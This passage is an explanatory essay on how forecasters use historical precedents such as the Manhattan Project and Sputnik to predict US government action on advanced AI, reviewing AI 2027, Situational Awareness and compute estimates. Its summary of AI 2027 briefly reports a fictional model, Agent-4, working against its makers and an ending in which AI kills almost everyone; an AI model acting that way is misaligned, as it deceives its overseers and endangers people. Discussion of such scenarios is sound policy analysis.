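# Historical analogies used to predict how the US government will act on advanced AI

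## Why AI forecasters reason from past government crises

Anyone who forecasts the development of advanced artificial intelligence also has to forecast what governments will do. Many of the most capable AI systems come from a handful of American companies, known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The future of those systems depends partly on whether the US government funds the labs, regulates them, gives them orders or takes them over. To predict which it will do, forecasters often use as precedents times when the government changed course quickly: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; the space programme that followed the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957; the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001; the bailouts of 2008; and the COVID-19 pandemic.

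Forecasters rely on precedents most when they write scenarios, which are dated stories, told month by month or year by year, of how AI develops and how people respond to it. Many forecasts give only the probability of a single event, such as the arrival by 2030 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A scenario writer also has to work out what happens after the event. If a model in the story learns to break into banks in March, the writer has to decide what the president does in April, whether Congress passes a law or only holds hearings, and which agency takes charge.

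The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a story. The team began at the present day and repeatedly asked "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, many times. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario alone in 2021. In an introduction reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he had meant to carry that earlier scenario to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

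The team based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which had all improved at fairly steady rates. It warns that everything after 2026 is much less certain, because AI then begins to speed up AI research. There is no similar trend data for White House decisions, such as how willing a president is to seize a data centre. A forecaster can instead use expert opinion, wargames in which people play the officials, or a theory of what officials want. History has an advantage over all of these because it provides dates and sums of money, and includes cases in which a government did within weeks what had looked politically impossible.

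The more detailed a scenario is, though, the less likely it is to be right in every detail. Suppose a scenario contains ten government decisions and the writer has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is then about 11 per cent. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that any such story will contain unlikely events, but answers that a story without them would be even less likely. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) instead wrote five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI advances and how few developers control it.

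### How a precedent becomes a forecast

The reasoning has four steps, whether or not the forecaster writes them down.

1. Pick a past case of US government action.
2. Identify its trigger, the event or realisation after which the government changed course.
3. Read off the response lag, which is the time from the trigger to a given government step (first money, first law, full-scale programme), and the form of intervention, which is the instrument the government used.
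4. Transfer both to AI: find the matching trigger in the AI story, add the lag, and have the government use the same instrument.

A careful forecaster may also adjust the lag, on the ground that AI moves faster than uranium enrichment or that Congress moves more slowly than it used to. The arithmetic is simple:

date of the government's step = date of the AI trigger + (historical lag ÷ speed-up factor)

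With a factor of 1 the old timetable carries over unchanged.

The choice of historical analogy can shift a forecast by years. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a frontier lab tells the White House that its newest model broke into the control systems of three electricity grids during a test. A forecaster who reasons from the pandemic expects emergency money and sweeping temporary restrictions by the middle of April 2028, with the labs still in private hands, because in March 2020 the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within a few weeks of the alarm. Another forecaster reasons from the Manhattan Project. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up an advisory committee and provided a few thousand dollars for research, but it launched a full-scale effort only in December 1941. On that pattern, the forecaster expects a committee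 and some small grants in 2028 and a government-run programme around the middle of 2030. Both histories appear in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI effort by 2027 or 2028.

So one event yields two forecasts, two years apart, that differ on who ends up running the technology. The second forecaster could also have got a different answer from the same precedent. If the lag is measured from 1941, when the British concluded that an atomic bomb was possible, it falls below a year and the government programme begins by early 2029. The forecaster has to choose a trigger before calculating the lag, even though historians can disagree about which trigger was the real one.

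The transfer in step four is the least reliable part. It works only if the new case resembles the old one in whatever made the old response fast or slow. That might be a war, an existing law, or that no private company yet owned what the government wanted. A forecaster who has not worked out which of these mattered cannot know whether the old lag applies to the new case.

### What Washington can do

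The form of intervention matters as much as the date, and "the government steps in" can mean very different things for a lab. The main forms are these:

- Funding: Congress or an agency pays for research, equipment or relief.
- Contract: an agency buys work from a company and writes conditions, such as security rules, into the deal.
- Compulsory order: the government uses a legal power to make a company do something, or stop doing it.
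- Ownership: the government takes shares in a company or acquires it outright.
- New agency: Congress or the president creates a body with its own staff and budget to deal with the problem.
- Regulation: the government sets binding rules for every company of a given kind, such as licences, tests or export limits.
- Voluntary agreement: companies promise the government to do something, and face no legal penalty if they break the promise.

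Nationalization means that the government takes ownership or full control of a company or an industry. Forecasters also speak of soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over the labs through contracts, security rules and oversight without changing who owns them. Two people who both predict that "the government will take over AI" may therefore mean different things, and a precedent for one kind of nationalization, such as the wartime seizure of a factory, is weak support for the other.

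### The government in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is an influential example of these choices made in full. According to the 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and the later ones do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

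In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Department of Defense quietly starts buying cyber work, data analysis and research from OpenBrain in late 2026. It uses an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they are "not at all confident" that this is the most likely arrangement and that they picked it for concreteness.

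In one of the chapters that Manuel reposted, set in February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials, who care most about its skill at hacking. One copy is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials think that is premature. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the ...". He holds off on major action and adds security requirements to the defence contract.

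The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. A rule added to the contract in May requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. When rival American companies ask in July for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, the president already sides with OpenBrain.

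By August, AI systems dominate AI research, and the White House tightens export limits on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also prepares a plan in case America's lead is threatened. The government would take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in a note that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the heads of those companies resisted, and suggest that the government might buy them off.

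In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends its contract again to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The story then splits into two endings, each following a 6–4 committee vote. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it decides to slow down, and in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "a form of soft nationalization". It works because the rivals' leaders consent. They do not sue, they accept token payments, and they get places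 in the new structure.

*AI 2027* predicts that the government will act mostly through contracts, without ever buying or seizing OpenBrain. The government responds to events very quickly. The theft and the response to it fall in the same month, as do the leak and the new committee, and three months pass between the DPA plan and its use. Congress issues subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, provides some payments to workers who have lost their jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that Congress and the courts fail to stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Alexander made a looser prediction about the labs' status in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an April 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He did not expect full nationalization, but thought the labs would "end up in the same bucket as uranium miners".

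The story cites little history to support its predictions of government action. The mood among officials in August is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. Past nuclear treaties "could provide a starting point" for talks with China, and diplomats consider international bodies modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The payments to displaced workers resemble those of the pandemic. A footnote compares a rogue AI that allies itself with a foreign power to Hernán Cortés, who allied with the Aztecs' local enemies. None of these comparisons supports the decisions that matter most for the labs, which are the refusal to nationalize, the contract committee and the use of the Defense Production Act. Neither the story nor its footnotes offer an earlier seizure, wartime programme or bailout as a model for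 those decisions, and the argument that stops nationalization in February is a proverb.

*AI 2027* bases its estimate of how fast OpenBrain could turn car plants into robot plants on American bomber production in the Second World War. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), that production went from nothing to one bomber an hour in three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the robot conversion would go about five times faster because superintelligent AIs would be directing it. With a speed-up factor of 5, the formula above reduces three years to about seven months. A reader can dispute either the three years or the factor of 5. The scenario gives no similar precedent for the president's decision in February 2027. The team lists wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among its sources, so its forecast of the government's conduct probably rests on role-play and judgement.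 That judgement may be good, but someone who doubts that tech executives could talk a president out of nationalization has no past case to check it against.

### Plan A, a recommendation

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo and Lifland had described *AI 2027* as a forecast, but one they hoped would not come true.

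In Plan A, superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at everything) would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Several alarming episodes convince the US government that it has lost control of events, but it fears that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint regime. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect. Private companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

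Alexander acknowledges that the team made America wise "by narrative fiat", while requiring every other country to behave believably. America's behavior in the story is an assumption, so a forecaster cannot count it as evidence of what Washington will do.

Alexander uses precedent to estimate how long such a deal would hold. The START treaties on nuclear arms and their successor lasted a few decades, until Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, he writes, barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two governments should aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Two cases that differ by a factor of ten or more are weak evidence for any particular number, although they do make a fifty-year pause look optimistic. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis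 and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. If Friedman was right, the form of the next intervention depends less on what the government did last time than on which proposals are ready when a crisis comes.

One reader who commented on the announcement thought the story had left out the obvious move, a government takeover of the AI companies, even though both presidential candidates in it try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The reader cited the Defense Production Act, past nationalizations and Prohibition, arguing that a country that once banned alcohol could surely take over some unpopular tech firms. Prohibition, however, followed decades of campaigning and needed a constitutional amendment, so it is better evidence that American politics can produce drastic policies than that it can produce them quickly.

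## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for forecasts in which the government takes charge of advanced AI. It took less than six years from the first warning to the first explosion, and official histories date almost every step, so forecasters can closely check the time between steps.

### From the first warning to the first law

In August 1939, Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that he believed Germany was backing the research. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, physicists had already approached the Army and the Navy but had not received funding.

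Roosevelt learned of the letter only on 11 October, when his friend Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, visited him. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Energy Department history, describes the president as noncommittal that day and convinced over breakfast the next morning. A uranium committee met on 21 October and soon asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own early account of the project, cites a memorandum of 20 February 1940 that records the first funding, $6,000 from the Army and Navy to buy materials. The money supported Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who were trying to start a chain reaction at Columbia University. Private foundations paid for most of the other uranium research through 1940.

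Roosevelt could decide quickly when someone he trusted brought him a plan. In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush won his approval in less than ten minutes for a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work. But Bush had no evidence that a bomb would be ready in time to matter. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, and in May 1941 its panel reported that a bomb would come at an indeterminate date, certainly not before 1945. A second panel reported in July and could not promise any immediate applications.

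A few days later Bush received a draft report from a British group, the MAUD Committee. Its physicists had calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, would produce an enormous explosion. Existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and Britain's scientists thought it could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and in January Roosevelt returned Bush's latest report with a handwritten OK and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

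The Army joined the project in 1942, as the work moved from laboratories to building sites. Its engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and in September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. The first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge.

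| Step | Date | Months after Einstein's letter | Months after the British report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium committee first meets | October 1939 | 2 | – |
| First money, $6,000 | February 1940 | 6 | – |
| British report reaches Bush | July 1941 | 23 | 0 |
| Roosevelt approves research, but not production | October 1941 | 26 | 3 |
| United States enters the war; Bush reorganises the work | December 1941 | 28 | 5 |
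| Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District | August 1942 | 36 | 13 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | December 1942 | 40 | 17 |
| Trinity test | July 1945 | 71 | 48 |
| Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 84 | 61 |

Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale effort to December 1941, 28 months after Einstein's letter. Gosling writes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", and the president did not authorise production until December 1942, which makes the lag 40 months. For the imaginary alarm of March 2028, using 40 months instead of 28 moves the government programme from the middle of 2030 to July 2031. If the alarm corresponds to the British report rather than to Einstein's letter, full-scale construction starts in August 2029.

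Aschenbrenner and Gosling also explain the slow start differently. Aschenbrenner blames incompetent officials. He says the British reached their conclusion in March 1941 but the American committee ignored their report for months, and he cites Szilard's belief that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In Gosling's account, Bush was impatient throughout but lacked a credible technical plan until the British supplied one. Slow officials may well delay action on AI too, but a shortage of evidence is less likely to, because a doubtful official in 2026 can use the technology, which nobody could do with a bomb in 1940.

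Roosevelt approved the research two months before Pearl Harbor, and the war then expanded its budget. By the spring of 1942 the project had plenty of money and too little time. A forecaster who applies the fast second half of the timetable to a peacetime AI alarm is assuming wartime spending without a war. The fear of a German bomb that drove this spending turned out to be misplaced. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not establish this until 1944. If AI follows the same pattern, Washington's beliefs about China's progress will influence US policy more than the progress itself.

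### A construction job run by companies

The US government had spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1945, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). About 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. The popular picture of the project is of physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, but Los Alamos received only about 4 per cent. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge alone cost almost seven times as much as the laboratory.

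Private companies built and ran these plants. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Union Carbide ran K-25. Groves spent the autumn of 1942 trying to recruit DuPont, the chemical company, for the plutonium work. He appealed to its managers' patriotism and told them that the project had high priority with the president. They resisted and warned him that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely even under the best circumstances, but DuPont took the job, and it built and operated Hanford. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone would not have produced the atomic bomb.

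The government worked mainly through contracts. It owned the plants and everything they produced, while the companies supplied engineers, managers and equipment. The private property it took was farmland. The Army acquired about 59,000 acres in Tennessee and moved the families off it. Groves did not need to seize a bomb company because none existed.

Government money also let the project delay choosing a method for making bomb material. In the spring of 1942 the scientists had four methods and could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. In November the leaders dropped one, the centrifuge, and took the other three straight to full scale without pilot plants, against all normal manufacturing practice. The electromagnetic plant broke down when it started up, and its first four production lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

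The programme grew quickly once Roosevelt had approved production. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the bomb had been little more than a theory. Because turnover was high, about half a million people worked on the project during the war, or one American in 250. Figures from an official history, which the historian Stan Norris posted under the same article, show that monthly spending rose from $0.9 million in December 1942 to $46 million a year later and $111 million in August 1944.

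The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the project's total cost at $2.2 billion through 1946, about fifteen times the original estimate. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and equalled 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* converts the wartime cost of $2 billion to between $30 billion and $50 billion today, depending on the method.

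Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites, and in February 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque. Secrecy freed Groves from most of the bargaining that peacetime politics would have required. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the bomb was used, made the government the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Congress did not allow private reactors until 1954.

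### Aschenbrenner's forecast of The Project

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, based his 2024 forecast in Situational Awareness on this history. In his account, the process starts with scientists' beliefs. A few people see what is coming, as Szilard did, and their colleagues dismiss them. Experimental results then accumulate until most leading scientists agree that a bomb, or AGI, is within reach. He expects each new generation of AI models to provide such evidence, as physics experiments did for fission.

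Aschenbrenner expects officials to then become alarmed, and he suggests several possible triggers: a model that helps novices make biological weapons, one that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. He thinks the last is fairly likely to be a major factor. In his scenario, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, and people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects this shift to be as late and as abrupt as the response to the pandemic in March 2020.

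In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that a government AGI project, which he calls The Project, will be under way by "late 26/27/28". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. He considers nationalization possible but expects a smoother arrangement, in which the labs would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud computing companies. This is close to soft nationalization, although a merger on this scale would go well beyond an ordinary defence contract.

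He concedes in a footnote that such an arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. He would also depart from the precedent on secrecy. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the bomb, he notes, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's senior officials. (He is right about Harry Truman, vice president in early 1945. Truman's predecessor, Henry Wallace, sat on the small group that set atomic policy.)

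Aschenbrenner insists that he is describing what will happen, not recommending it, but much of his argument is about why the government would be needed. He says that no startup can keep Chinese intelligence out, that no chief executive should command a technology with this much military power, and that safety decisions in a race will have to be made week by week, more like wartime decisions than regulation. The government could fail to act even if all of this is true. His prediction therefore relies on officials seeing the danger as he does, and he needs the precedent of the atomic bomb to support that assumption.

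The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner made it famous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project could work, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. It reports severe vulnerabilities in the security of frontier AI and concludes that a national project would be hard to set up and to protect. The vulnerabilities support Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs cannot defend themselves, but the difficulty of setting up a project casts some doubt on a timetable in which everyone is working at a secure site within months.

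Part of the first step seems to have happened by the end of 2026. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the defence news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. However, the labs have not merged, and the White House spent the autumn collecting voluntary commitments from them. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, since it runs until the end of 2028, but the earliest date he gave has passed.

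### What the precedent predicts

If the US government handles advanced AI as it handled the atomic bomb, its effort will be slow and underfunded for about two years after the first serious warning. Then a credible technical finding will coincide with a national emergency. Within about a year and a half, the government will be running a central programme, keeping it secret even from most of Congress, and building faster than any peacetime agency would attempt. It will establish a legal monopoly last. Aschenbrenner also expects speed and central control, but he expects the government to use contracts instead of ownership and private companies to regain their civilian market once the danger has passed.

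Whether the pattern applies to AI depends on what made it possible. The Congressional Research Service considered the same question for energy research in 2009, when politicians were calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. It found that the bomb programme had three advantages besides money: a threat policymakers took seriously, a single clear goal, and a government that was itself the customer. Energy research had several competing goals, and its results had to sell on the open market.

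AI fits the first condition fairly well but the third poorly, since businesses and the public buy most of what the labs sell. The goal is also less clear than it looks, because researchers still argue over what would count as AGI, whereas a bomb either explodes or does not. An AI project could choose a narrower target, such as a model that can defend military networks, but it would then have less reason to absorb whole companies.

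Ownership is a larger difference. The historian Adam Tooze argues that political economy is what separates AI from the bomb. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project in the 1940s would not have crashed the stock market. A president who took over the labs in 2026 would interfere with the savings of millions of shareholders. Whereas DuPont's managers risked their time and reputation on a project they doubted, the owners of an AI lab would be handing over their main product, and would have every reason to fight or to demand a very high price.

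### What the money would buy

In 1942 nobody but the government would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven ways to separate uranium, whereas AI companies already spend on that scale. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the hardware in the United States suited to AI training was worth around $99 billion in mid-2025. That is two to three times the cost of the entire bomb project in today's money. The paper projects from sales trends that such hardware would cost an average of about $230 billion a year over the next few years. This is roughly 0.75 per cent of the GDP it assumes, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project at its peak.

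They then estimated how much computation a national project could use to train a model. The largest model they knew of had taken about 4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, but they used the higher figure of $244 billion, the equivalent of NASA's whole budget at the height of the Moon programme. They assumed that the government would spend this sum every year for three years, that 80 per cent would go on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power every year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

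A second estimate, which pools all the American AI hardware that existing trends would produce, gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run of mid-2025 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. By the same calculation, a budget equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's training run.

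Berg and Ho think electricity would not stop the project. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as Groves could use a top priority rating to get scarce materials. Berg and Ho are less sure about timing. Large training runs need smaller experiments beforehand, and a war over Taiwan, where many of the chips are made, could cut off supply when the government most wanted a project.

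Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would speed up the growth in computing power by about two years. The most useful result for a forecaster is that about one of those years would come from consolidation alone. Putting the country's chips under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, even if the country bought no more chips than already planned. Money, the Manhattan Project's main tool, would therefore add relatively little. An AI project would have to take or borrow computers from companies that are using them, a problem Groves never faced.

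Pooling hardware may also achieve less than the Epoch figures suggest. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had done more than added computing power to improve models in recent years, although he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, the government would also have to guard ideas, which people can take with them when they change jobs, whereas the bomb project's most valuable asset sat in enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington state. This strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy but also makes secrecy harder to achieve.

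### A bomb or a power supply

Aschenbrenner infers from AI's importance in war that the government will take control of it. Electricity is a counterexample. Modern armies need it to build and use their weapons, and it spread quickly and gave the countries that had it a huge advantage. Yet the US government never ran a secret project to control it. Private companies generate most of the supply, and the armed forces are customers. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet have similar histories.

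The government can leave such industries alone because it needs to guard only the last few steps of making a weapon. A rival with unlimited electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception because the state controls an unusually large part of the production chain, from processing the material to the finished warhead.

Whether AI is more like a weapon or a general-purpose technology such as electricity depends on how much must be added to a trained model before it is militarily useful. If an army must first combine the model with secret data, special software and its own plans, the Pentagon could restrict access to those additions and buy the model like any other supply. In 2024 there was some evidence that models needed such additions. GPT-4 on its own solved about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of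 real software repairs, while Devin, a program that let a model work through a task in steps, solved between 14 and 23 per cent. That evidence is weaker now because the labs have since trained the models themselves to work as agents. If a foreign government can gain the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers by copying a model's weights, the model is much closer to a finished weapon.

Aschenbrenner could answer that frontier AI, unlike electricity, may have two hard steps that a government could deny to its rivals, the enormous cluster of chips that trains the model and the weights that come out of it. Uranium enrichment was such a step for the bomb. In *Locked Down*, Leicht makes the broader historical argument that nation states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to surveillance and supercomputers.

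In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also says that nuclear technology had civilian uses, and that private companies built power stations once the government had its weapons. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, and later used what it had learned from military aircraft in the 707 airliner. In both cases national security uses came before commercial ones, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using AI before the government had decided what to do about it. Boeing also stayed a private company throughout, which fits the contractor relationship that Aschenbrenner expects but gives little support to the idea that the government must gather the whole field into one project.

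Timing is another difficulty for the analogy. If the government waits for a terrifying demonstration before acting, it may come from a model that can already do AI research, with several competitors only months behind. Taking over the leading lab would then give the government a short head start at best. Control is far easier if the alarming model arrives years before one that can improve AI by itself, because officials would have time to restrict large stocks of chips. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because the United States had the only serious programme and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Officials faced with a human-level system would probably demand a say in how the lab runs it, whatever the state of the competition, but that is much less than The Project.

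### Who would hold the button

A different objection to Aschenbrenner's appeal to a "sane chain of command" is that nuclear analogies are pushing AI policy in the wrong direction, as Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks in September. She thinks people who use these analogies have paid too little attention to how the two technologies differ in command, safety and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants the government to gain time to deal with the many threats AI poses.

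Command is her clearest example. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which could kill millions of people within the hour. The head of a frontier lab also makes decisions alone that could harm millions, but the harm would come after a model's release, when other people use it to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Nuclear policy has no equivalent to the public release of a product that anyone can use and improve. A military chain of command governs how the government uses its own weapons, but does much less to control a model that is already on sale.

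Gibbons does think the comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much power. But she points out that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to the president would leave the same worry. Aschenbrenner replies that courts, elections, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". That is a reasonable argument for preferring the state to a company, but it is not evidence that the state will take control. The bomb is also a poor example of those restraints at work, because Congress knew almost nothing about it until Hiroshima.

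Nuclear specialists LaRoche and Panda raised related doubts in an October 2026 podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. They argued that the urgent task for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons, is to govern it at home before attempting international frameworks.

### Manhattan Projects in name

American officials have repeatedly invoked the Manhattan Project when discussing AI since late 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recalls. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a later post from his department saying that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win.

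The commission's proposals were much more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a top defence priority rating on the supplies they need. The Manhattan Project also used contracts and priority ratings, but the commission did not propose government ownership or a merged laboratory. The commission can only advise, so its recommendation had no automatic effect.

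The Genesis Mission came closer to being a real programme. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research using its national laboratories' computers and data. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Tooze notes that the White House tied the mission directly to the Manhattan Project. He thinks the comparison is meant to sound urgent and dramatic while reassuring people, and that it hides what is new about AI, which grew out of private companies, search engines and advertising.

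The mission takes the form of a government research programme that uses AI. The order could not appropriate money, which only Congress can do, and it left the frontier labs, their chips and their models in private hands. The government's response to the energy crisis of the 1970s also fell short of the wartime comparison made for it. President Carter called the crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy research then peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP, a quarter of the bomb project's share, according to the Congressional Research Service.

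## Sputnik and Apollo

The space race gives forecasters a peacetime precedent that Congress and the public could follow as it happened. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States created new agencies and funded education, under a president who thought the alarm was overdone. President Kennedy, from the other party, decided to go to the Moon more than three and a half years after the launch. The decision followed a different Soviet success, and Kennedy was looking for a race he could win. Commentators often merge these events into one story. The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, for example, credits Sputnik with having "catalyzed the Apollo Program". A forecaster who does the same will expect a Moon programme far too soon after the shock.

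### A calm president and a year of reforms

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. According to NASA, the 84-kilogram sphere had crossed the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it. President Eisenhower's officials were planning spy satellites and wanted other countries to accept that a satellite could fly over anyone's territory. Sputnik had just done so without a diplomatic protest. NASA's history of its own origins quotes the defence official Donald Quarles, who remarked after talking to Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

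Eisenhower was just as calm in public. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). He said that the American satellite was a scientific project, that its budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million, and that nobody had ever asked him for money to speed it up. He conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets.

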